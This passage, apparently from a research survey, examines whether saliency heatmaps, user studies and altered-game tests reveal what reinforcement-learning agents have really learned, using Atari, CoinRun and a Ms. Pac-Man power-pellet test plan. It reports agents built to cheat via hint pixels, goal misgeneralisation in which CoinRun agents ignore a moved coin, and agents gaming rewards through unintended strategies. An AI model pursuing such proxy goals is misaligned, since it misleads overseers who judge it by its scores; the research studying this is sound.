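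In this example, the maps do contain a clue, because the opponent's brightness shows how much each agent relies on it. Someone who already suspected the shortcut could have found it this way. The researchers found it by reading a decision tree, where the relation between the paddles was explicit, whereas a viewer of the map would have had to guess it.

### Measuring attention and checking it against behaviour

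Beylier and colleagues (2025) try to make saliency more useful by checking their profiles of each object's relevance against how agents behave. They trained ten agents with each of four methods: the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO, DQN, and DQN's descendant QR-DQN.

In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the relevance in DQN and QR-DQN agents, but only about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured

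Δr = (reward after the change − reward before) / reward before

A Δr of −1 means the agent lost all its reward, and 0 means the change had no effect. DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1, while A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, a change that covers a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any agent, so a general sensitivity to colour changes does not explain the drop in the DQN and QR-DQN agents.

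QR-DQN agents scored about 400 points, the same as A2C and PPO, but still collapsed when the bricks changed colour, so the score would not have revealed this weakness. The comparison is limited because the four methods fall into two families that differ in other ways, some of which could affect both the profiles and the fragility. The profiles also differed consistently between methods in all four games tested, which is a reason not to assume that the results of Atrey and colleagues, who used only A2C, would be the same for other agents.

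The two-ball version of Pong links attention to choice more directly. In one variant, the second ball earned nothing, while in another, the agent got a point each time its paddle hit that ball. When agents could reach only one ball, they most often went for the one with more relevance, and swapping the colours made no difference. Agents in the first variant also gave some relevance to the worthless ball and sometimes played it, so the relevance profile reflected a habit that the reward's designers had not intended.

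A third experiment is less convincing. Beylier and colleagues trained a simulated arm with 26 muscles to press one of four buttons, depending on the colour of a display. The agents relied more on proprioception, the sense of the arm's own position, than on vision, which suggested that they had memorised where the buttons were. Agents trained with buttons that moved by 10 cm attended more to the buttons (p = 0.009, with ten agents in each group), but the difference was inconclusive with plain gradient maps. These agents also performed far worse, scoring an average of −4.5 against 76.4, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they had to look at. Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would have been a more direct test.

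Each successful experiment tests a narrow prediction, such as "agents that rely on the bricks will fail if the bricks look different", on many agents. These experiments establish which object an agent depends on, but they show less about what it does with that object. Recolouring the bricks, for instance, doesn't show whether DQN aims at tunnels. The researchers acknowledge that adding up relevance by object may hide relations such as distance and speed, which the Pong shortcut and most claims about ghosts depend on.

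For Ms. Pac-Man, their labels cover the player, the ghosts, the remaining lives, the fruit and the score, but neither kind of pellet. They also use only frames in which no labelled objects overlap, which leaves out the moment when the player catches a ghost.

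## What people conclude when they see the heatmaps

Whether a heatmap misleads depends partly on the viewer. Researchers can measure this by showing people agents with and without heatmaps and asking what they conclude, but few do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

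### A cheat in plain sight

The best result in favour of heatmaps comes from agents that Greydanus and colleagues built in 2018 to cheat. They trained the agents to copy a strong expert agent's moves and added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame showing the move the expert would make, so the agents could copy it using only these pixels. Control agents had the same training with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames, both kinds scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. But their heatmaps clearly differed in all three games tested.

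Next, 31 students watched videos of one cheating agent and one control agent playing Breakout, first without heatmaps and then with them. They answered the question of which agent had the more robust strategy as follows:

| Answer | Video only | Video with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Cheating agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

After the plain video, 67.7% of the students thought the cheating agent mainly used the ball, and after the heatmap video, the same percentage said it used the hint pixels.

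The improvement for the control agent is a difference of seven people. All the students saw the heatmaps second, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so watching a second time may explain part of the change. The cheat was also unusually easy to spot, because the hints were a visible patch with no role in Breakout. Misuse of a power pellet would be harder to spot, because the pellet is a normal part of its game.

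The control agent was "robust" only in the sense that it didn't read the hints. It had learned by copying an expert, and the researchers did not test it in an altered game. The students who chose it were right that it was sounder than an agent that read the hints, but that doesn't show it had a general strategy.

### How the maps changed the researchers' minds

Greydanus and colleagues also used heatmaps to study their own strongest agents. Their Pong agent won over 95% of its games, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From the plain video, they thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, almost nothing in the heatmap was bright except the agent's own paddle, and the ball itself stayed dark until the agent had hit it. They concluded that the agent was carrying out a precise series of moves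 that worked because the game was deterministic, and that it had overfit to this opponent.

This less flattering reading may well be right, but they did not test it, for example by moving the ball slightly off its usual path. The ball could also have been dark because the agent was following it from memory, which these maps do not show.

In Space Invaders, the researchers were unsure whether the agent sprayed shots at clusters of aliens or picked targets. They decided that it aimed, because the action-score map highlighted one alien before the agent shot at it and the value map then highlighted the same alien. In Breakout, the value map lit up at the far left of the wall within 20 frames and stayed bright there for the next 70, which they described as a "tunneling mode". They had expected possible tunnel sites to be bright from early in the game. Maps of agents saved at different stages of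 training suggested that attention started out unfocused and that the Space Invaders agents only later began to aim.

They also looked at agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of several partly trained agents highlighted corridors but not the ghosts or the player's figure. Corridors change appearance as the figure eats the dots, so the researchers suspected that these agents used them to locate the figure. This led them to check the rewards, and they noticed that the agents weren't penalized for being caught by a ghost. They did not retrain an agent with a penalty to see whether its map would then highlight the ghosts. In Frostbite, the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen but not the platform the agent had to jump to, and in Enduro it highlighted distant mountains but not the car ahead.

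The researchers already knew from the low scores that something was wrong with these agents, and the maps gave them an idea of where to look. If that idea was wrong, they would only waste an experiment. But misreading the heatmap of a strong agent could lead someone to trust the agent.

### Satisfaction, trust and prediction

User studies measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: satisfaction (whether people say an explanation is clear or useful), trust (whether they would rely on the agent), and correct prediction (whether they can say what the agent will do next). Trust is well placed only if it matches what the agent can do. A heatmap could increase satisfaction and trust without improving prediction, and only prediction tests whether a viewer has understood the agent's policy.

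In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) measured satisfaction, trust, and how well people could describe an agent's strategy. The researchers trained three agents on Ms. Pac-Man. One got the usual points, one got a reward only for eating power pellets, and one got the usual points but was penalized when a ghost caught it.

The 134 participants, recruited online, watched a video summary of each agent made up of five short clips. Some saw randomly chosen clips, and others saw clips chosen by a program called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The program picks moments when the choice of action matters because the best action has a much higher Q-value than the second best, and it avoids picking similar moments. Half of the participants in each group also saw a heatmap over the video.

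In the retrospection task, participants described each agent's strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it. The researchers scored the picks against answers they had written beforehand, and a perfect score over the three agents would be 7. In the comparison task, participants chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf. This measures trust, with the agents' real scores as the correct answer. The results were:

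| Clips | Heatmap | Object score | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction after retrospection (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.5 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Selected | No | 2.5 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Selected | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Well-chosen clips helped much more than heatmaps did. Without heatmaps, well-chosen clips significantly improved both the object score and the choice of agent. Adding heatmaps did not significantly improve any measure. Adding them to random clips may have been harmful, since the object score fell by half. The researchers used a one-sided test for improvement, and the p-value of 0.965 is consistent with a decline.

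Two results favoured heatmaps but were not quite statistically significant. People who saw random clips chose the better agent somewhat more often with a heatmap (p = 0.062), and people who saw selected clips wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies with one (p = 0.088). However, the better descriptions came mainly from participants who wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. The scoring counted this answer as correct for all three agents, so people could earn the point by reporting where the heatmap was bright.

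Most participants didn't mention the heatmaps when they justified their answers. In pilot studies, some people saw an agent whose attention was spread out because it had not yet learned what was important, and thought it was good because it seemed to be considering more information.

The type of heatmap may partly explain the poor results. Huber and colleagues ran the weight-scrambling test on their heatmaps and found that the maps depended too little on the layers nearest the output, so they did not distinguish well between actions. A moving heatmap is also harder to follow than a still one.

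### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, directly measured how well people could predict an agent's choices. Their 124 participants had no training in AI and watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to choose one of four areas of the map to attack. Participants first predicted its choice, then saw what it did, together with heatmaps, "reward bars", both or neither. Reward bars split the agent's expected future reward by source, such as damage to enemies or to friends. The researchers told participants that the heatmaps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", so participants had reason to interpret them as they would a person's gaze.

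At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both heatmaps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Taken separately, reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), while the effect of heatmaps was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The heatmaps may have helped people notice that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 participants who mentioned this had seen them.

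None of the explanations consistently improved predictions, and participants did not get better as the session went on. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, no group did better than chance (25%). At three other decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants with both tried to account for everything they had seen, while someone with no explanation could succeed with a simple rule, such as assuming that the agent would attack the weakest enemy.

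Anderson and colleagues warn that averages can hide an explanation's effects, because it may help in some situations and hurt in others. Still, their results show that people can get better at describing an agent without getting better at predicting its actions. Huber and colleagues report that Iyer and colleagues, who developed object maps, also asked people to predict an agent's actions and found no clear advantage from saliency maps.

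### Faults that viewers are not looking for

The students who spotted the hint pixels had a sound agent for comparison, and the cheat was visible in every frame. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case with image classifiers. They trained faulty models to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Adding the signal to a picture switched a faulty model's answer to the class associated with that signal more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for a sound model.

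In the user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible irrelevant signals and did not tell the other. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
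|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The heatmaps made people more cautious about the faulty model, but the median rating fell only to the middle of the scale. Warning people about the signals did not lower it further. Only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model, and only when they had been warned. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance, so someone must already suspect the fault.

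The researchers also compared the maps without human viewers and found that maps of a faulty model showed little sign of the fault on pictures that did not contain the signal. The same problem could arise with an agent whose rule fails only in unusual mazes, because heatmaps of ordinary play might look normal.

The heatmaps also gave false alarms. When the researchers added a tag to a picture, the heatmap often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. For dog pictures, plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to a map that marked only the tag, while two unrelated natural images score below 0.005. A viewer who rejected every model whose heatmap highlighted the tag would therefore reject some that ignored it.

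*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, is more optimistic. It proposes a way to score explanation methods on detecting unknown signals and argues that some of them may be effective. Even if a map contains enough information to reveal a fault, though, a person still has to notice it and interpret it correctly.

### Trust in an agent built to fail

More recent work shows that another kind of explanation can help people find a fault. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a simple virtual world, always with the same layout. They then moved, blocked or removed objects, which made the agents fail or work inefficiently. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of each attempt. For each snapshot, 37 of them also saw a generated picture of what the surroundings should have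 looked like for the agent to take the right action.

Participants chose the cause of the failure from 16 combinations of object and change. They answered correctly 64.9% of the time with the generated pictures and 26.5% of the time without them. The pictures may have helped so much because, unlike heatmaps, they suggest what change in the world would have led to a different action.

Participants who had the pictures also gave higher ratings for satisfaction and trust. The higher trust is odd because Singh and colleagues had deliberately overfit the agents to one layout, so someone who understood the failures should have trusted the agents less in a new one. Participants may have been rating the error report rather than the agent, since one item on the trust questionnaire is about being wary of "the tool". The ratings alone can't show which they were rating, so researchers studying misplaced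 trust need to ask people what they would rely on the agent to do and then check whether it can do it.

### Maps that resemble a human's gaze

People find a heatmap reassuring partly because it highlights what a skilled player would watch. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether this resemblance is a sign of competence. They trained a network on expert players' eye-tracking data to predict where an expert would look in any frame, then compared its predictions with perturbation maps of agents playing six Atari games.

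The average correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted human gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after. During training, changes in this resemblance closely followed changes in the game score, with an average correlation of 0.81. In five games, agents trained by other methods also tended to score higher when their maps were more human-like (r = 0.63). A human-looking map is therefore some evidence that an agent plays well.

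It is weaker evidence of a general strategy, because the agents played the same games they had trained on, without sticky actions. The correlation was already 0.17 before training, so a map can slightly resemble a human one just because conspicuous objects affect an untrained network.

Guo and colleagues then looked at 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less human-like than usual, and in one example the agent overlooked an enemy that a human would have watched. But in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like than usual. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, the map highlighted the player's character and the approaching ghost, roughly where a human would look, but the agent still ran into the ghost.

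The researchers describe this as good perception with a bad policy. The heatmap may resemble human gaze partly because a ghost right beside the figure is likely to affect both where a person looks and what the network outputs. An observer who judged the agent by this heatmap would have been reassured just before the agent made a fatal mistake.

### The closest test of the power pellet error

None of these studies tests the power pellet error directly, but Towers and colleagues come closest. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating power pellets and blue ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people a game frame with an explanation of the agent's decision and asked which of the four goals the agent had, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods.

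| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next move | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Heatmap (SARFA) | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

With heatmaps, people did no better than chance. They were confident or very confident in almost half of their answers, but even those answers were no more accurate than chance. People thought they understood the description of the next move almost as well as the video, but they answered correctly about half as often with the description.

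For each of the four goals, the most common answer among people who saw a heatmap was wrong. They most often mistook the agent trained to eat dots for the one that ate power pellets and hunted ghosts. As in the power pellet clip, viewers credited the agent with a plan that its training had not rewarded.

Participants also made this mistake with the video explanation, where they took the dot-eating agent for the ghost hunter in 46 answers and were correct in about 41. The comparison between methods also favours the video, because it shows the agent playing while the heatmap shows only one frame. Some participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing, and the survey had no attention checks after the introductory questions.

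Identifying an agent's goal is also different from predicting how it will behave in a new situation. Someone could recognise an agent trained to eat power pellets and ghosts without knowing whether it would still do so in an unfamiliar maze. A direct test would need two agents that play alike in the usual maze, only one of which saves power pellets until ghosts are near. One group of people would watch plain clips, and another the same clips with heatmaps. Both groups would predict what each agent would do with a power pellet nearby and the ghosts far away, and the researchers would then run the agents to check the predictions.

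## Testing an agent in altered games and unseen levels

A general strategy should work in situations the agent has never met, so the most direct way to test for one is to observe the agent in such situations. Researchers can generate new levels of the same game or change a feature that never varied in training. An agent can do well on new levels and still fail when one such feature changes.

### Levels the agent has not seen

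In 2018, the most common benchmarks scored agents in the same environments they had trained in. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to separate training from testing. The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on others from the same program. The difference between the agent's training and test scores is the generalisation gap.

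They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. One network had the same design as DQN's, and the other was deeper. The percentages of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions, were:

| Training levels | DQN's design, training levels | DQN's design, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
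| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new levels. The agents with the highest training scores generalised worst, so choosing agents by training score would have meant picking the wrong ones. In a maze game from the same study, it took about 128,000 training mazes to completely close the gap between performance on training mazes and on new ones, while Atari's Ms. Pac-Man has only four mazes.

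Cobbe and colleagues also mention work by Zhang and others in which agents memorised particular mazes despite sticky actions and random starting points. Performing well under those disturbances, as some Atari agents do, is therefore weaker evidence of a general strategy than performing well on new levels.

A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The researchers also imitated Atari games by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels, each leading to the next. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels came in random sequences, the agents turned out to have "learned almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

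The Procgen game Chaser is modelled on Ms. Pac-Man. Every level has a new maze, with three stars in different parts of it that make the enemies vulnerable for a short time. An agent can't memorize where the stars are. This removes one rival explanation for a power pellet being bright on a heatmap, which is that the agent has learned its location. But the game's description lists rewards only for collecting orbs and finishing the level, not for eating enemies. A good Chaser agent might use stars only to escape, so we would learn little from its behaviour about whether a Ms. Pac-Man agent plans to hunt ghosts.

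New levels differ only in the features that the level generator varies. CoinRun's generator varies features including the platforms, obstacles and monsters, but it always places the coin at the right-hand end of the level.

### When the coin moves

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, more than enough to close the gap in the table above. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully.

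The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. In every training level, getting the coin and going right had led to the same reward, so training did not favour getting the coin. An agent that got stuck or died would instead show a failure of capability.

To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is the path's average probability across agents with various possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its average probability across simple devices that react to what is in front of them without pursuing a goal. Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent earns little reward and that p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, they could calculate both probabilities.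 The probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old location and 0.07 for mostly random paths. The calculation is impractical for larger games, so for CoinRun they relied on watching the agents and running further experiments.

A raw success rate can look like partial success and hide the problem. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeats the experiment with an agent that got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to show how often a player picks up the coin just by passing through, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues measured their own baseline by making the coin invisible.

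Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with the coin placed somewhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level. So the number of training levels matters less than whether some of them separate the intended goal from its stand-ins.

Langosco and colleagues also drew gradient maps of the value estimate, which marked the wall at the end of the level at least as strongly as the coin. When they compared value estimates over 950 images, the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. Up to this point, the maps were a useful guide. But when they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The wall affected the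 value estimate, but the policy was simply to keep going right. A viewer might have concluded from the maps that the agent was heading for the wall, and only the altered game showed that this was wrong.

Another of their experiments is more like the power pellet case. Agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. When the researchers tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. A power pellet, like a key, is mainly useful for getting something else, and an agent might learn to seek power pellets whether or not there are ghosts to eat.

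### Atari games made easier

An agent may fail in an altered game because the alteration made the game harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by making games easier. Their software, HackAtari, edits the console's memory while a game runs and offers more than 200 variations of Atari games. They tested trained agents for 30 episodes per setting, without further training. For comparison, 128 people practised a normal game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

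The table shows some of the scores before and after each change. Agents trained with the IMPALA method held up best among those that learn directly from the screen.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, monkeys and coconuts removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, enemies removed | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Freeway, traffic stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
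| Pong, opponent stops after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games compared, while even IMPALA agents lost more than half their score in 10 of them. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels coped well with colour changes but still lost a lot of their score when the gameplay changed.

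The comparison somewhat favours the human players. They were beginners with little skill to lose, and in the altered Pong they did only slightly better than the PPO agents. They could also learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. A sample instruction page for Freeway tells players that the cars are stopped. But these advantages can't explain the results in Kangaroo or Seaquest, where beginners scored thousands of points and the agents scored nothing.

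An agent can score zero in an altered game without having relied on a false cue. In Kangaroo, a mother has to climb to her joey, but the player can also earn points by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that agents prefer punching monkeys to rescuing the joey, so removing the monkeys took away their source of points. The agents had learned an effective way to earn the reward, but not the strategy a spectator would probably have assumed they were using.

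The Ms. Pac-Man result needs the most care, because people did worse in the new maze too. The researchers suggest that the players were tired or had memorised safe routes. To compare players of different skill, they calculate

C = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where M and M′ are a player's scores before and after the change, and R and R′ are the scores of random moves. For PPO, this is [(357 − 202) − (7,225 − 244)] / (7,225 − 244) ≈ −0.98, so the agent lost 98% of its advantage over random play. People lost about 37%. On the other hand, an agent trained with M-DQN, a variant of DQN, still scored 1,412 in the new maze, about twice as much as the people. The new maze therefore shows that the agents' skill depended heavily on the old one, but not that every agent plays it worse than a beginner.

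### Games that are new to the player

These Atari agents cannot learn once training ends. Systems built on large language models can take notes and revise their ideas during a game, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this ability. The benchmark puts a player into unfamiliar puzzle games without stating the rules or the goal, and measures how efficiently the player works them out. At its launch in March, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1%.

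Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by December with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

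*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model and no internet access. The system tests its guesses about a game's rules with short sequences of actions, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Its weights are not trained on the test games.

So the failures of Atari agents don't show what AI systems in general could do with an unfamiliar game at the end of 2026. But a high score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that a system can learn a new game while playing it, whereas the claim about power pellets is about a fixed policy that has finished learning. The scores also depend on both the model and its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement for an earlier model, GPT-5.6,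 to keeping its previous reasoning available and compacting its history. A claim tested with those settings on might not hold when they are off.

### A test plan for the power pellet

The observer of the Ms. Pac-Man clip concluded that the agent understands what power pellets are for. To test this, researchers have to decide what it means before they see any results. One version would be:

*In any of the four Atari mazes, with a power pellet on any corridor square, the agent eats the pellet when a dangerous ghost is within 6 steps and the agent can reach the pellet first. It leaves the pellet alone when every ghost is more than 20 steps away. While ghosts are edible, it chases only those it can catch in time.*

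The numbers 6 and 20 are examples. In a real study, researchers would base them on how skilled players behave. They would also fix the length of each trial, say at 200 steps, and exclude positions where no clear prediction follows from the claim, such as when the power pellet is the last dot in the maze.

The plan then varies four features. Each has settings for which the claim and a simpler rule predict different behaviour:

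| Feature | Settings | If the claim is true | Under a simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet position | Usual corner, or another corridor square | Goes to the pellet in either place | Goes to the usual corner |
| Ghost distance | Within 6 steps, or beyond 20 | Eats the pellet only when ghosts are near | Eats it in both cases, as it would any dot |
| Edible time left | Enough to catch a ghost, or too little | Chases only when there is enough time | Chases anything blue |
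| Colour | Usual, or new shades for pellets and dangerous ghosts | Behaves the same | Ignores the pellet or stops avoiding ghosts |

Changing the ghosts' colour could make the test misleading, because blue signals that a ghost is edible. If the researchers painted dangerous ghosts blue, an agent that approached them would be responding sensibly to false information. They should change only colours that carry no such meaning. Colour is still worth testing because networks can depend on it heavily. When Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents to reach a yellow line, the agents later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

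An agent that sees only the last four frames can't remember when it ate the pellet, so it can't tell how much longer the ghosts will stay edible unless the screen shows it. The claim about such an agent should cover only moments when the screen gives some sign of the time left.

Because moving ghosts away may also reopen the routes to other dots, the test needs a control. In half of the trials, the researchers replace the power pellet with an ordinary pellet and leave everything else as it was. They then record how often the agent goes to that square. The results for two imaginary agents might look like this:

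| Agent | Power pellet, ghosts near | Ordinary pellet, ghosts near | Power pellet, ghosts far | Ordinary pellet, ghosts far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves power pellets for ghosts | 95% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Eats the nearest dot and chases anything blue | 70% | 70% | 60% | 60% |

Testing with an ordinary pellet can distinguish these agents, which the observer's clip could not do. If an agent goes to an ordinary pellet just as often when ghosts are near, it is not treating the power pellet as protection or as a chance to hunt, so the claim is false. The claim also fails if the agent eats power pellets just as readily when ghosts are far away, or if it runs to the usual corner after the pellet has moved. The researchers should write down in advance that these results would refute the claim, because they would otherwise be easy to explain away.

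An agent could fail this test and still play well. If its training rewards gave it little reason to save power pellets, eating them early might be a good policy. The failure would refute only the observer's claim about how the agent plays.

HackAtari already has two edits that would help. One keeps all ghosts edible for the whole game, and the other locks them in the middle of the maze. In both cases, a power pellet is worth only its own few points. An agent that still made long detours to reach one would resemble the agents that collected useless keys. None of the Ms. Pac-Man edits that Blüml and colleagues list moves a power pellet, so the researchers would have to write that edit themselves.

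Researchers should change the features one at a time first, because a failure then has a clear cause. But an agent that copes with a moved pellet alone, and with nearby ghosts alone, may still fail when it faces both, so they should test combinations next. Two settings for each of four features give 16 combinations. With 300 trials of 200 steps for each combination, the test takes 960,000 steps, or 16 minutes at 1,000 steps a second. The ordinary-pellet controls would double that.

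Researchers need to compare all of these results with the agent's behaviour in unaltered states. If an agent behaves as claimed in 80% of normal states and 78% of altered ones, its habit carries over well, though the habit is not very reliable. If the rate falls from 99% to 60%, the habit depends on the usual layout. To check that the editing software itself doesn't affect the agent, researchers can save and reload a normal state without changing anything, and the agent should behave the same. They can also hide the pellet from the agent while leaving it in the game, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, to measure how often the agent eats it by accident.

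### What 300 trials without a failure establish

Suppose the agent behaves as claimed in all 300 trials. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. An agent that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials, so the researchers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

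As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes around 3,000 trials. The 114 runs through the permeable wall put the rate of exceptions below about 2.6%. Thirty episodes without a failure would only put the failure rate below about 9.5%, so Blüml and colleagues used samples large enough to reveal a collapse but too small to show that an agent is reliable.

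A few failures do not necessarily refute a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. With one failure in 300 trials, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the researchers would need 473 trials in total, with no more than one failure, to bring it back to 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, they would see seven or more failures in 300 trials only about 3% of the time, so they could reasonably decide in advance to treat seven failures as a refutation. With one to six failures, they would need more trials to settle the question.

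The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. The Atari emulator is deterministic, so running the same agent from the same state 300 times without added randomness amounts to one trial. Successive frames of one game are not independent either. The result applies only to the agent tested, and a second agent trained by the same method is a different network that needs its own test.

More importantly, the bound holds only for states drawn the same way as those tested. Suppose the agent always fails when ghosts approach from both sides of a moved pellet, and this happens in one of every 1,000 states the researchers draw. They have a 74% chance of never seeing the failure in 300 trials, and the 1% bound would be correct. In a different maze, the same situation might come up every few seconds. A real example is CoinRun, where an agent could solve thousands of unseen levels with the coin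 at the end and still run past a coin placed anywhere else.

Pooling the trials can also hide a weakness in one combination. If the 300 trials are spread over all 16 combinations, each gets about 19, and 19 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate for that combination is below about 15%. To support the claim for every combination, a tester has to run the full 300 trials on each one.

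### Whether an altered game is a fair test

An agent that never saw a power pellet outside its usual corners had no chance to learn what to do with one elsewhere. It did everything its training required, just as the CoinRun agents earned all the reward they could. This would be a serious objection to testing the agent in an altered game if the purpose were to grade the agent or its training method.

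But the test is of the observer's claim that the agent understands power pellets, which isn't limited to pellets in their usual corners. The defenders can narrow the claim to the four mazes with every pellet in its usual place. Moving a pellet is then outside the claim's range, and new starting positions and ghost movements are enough to test it. The narrower claim, however, gives nobody a reason to trust the agent in a fifth maze.

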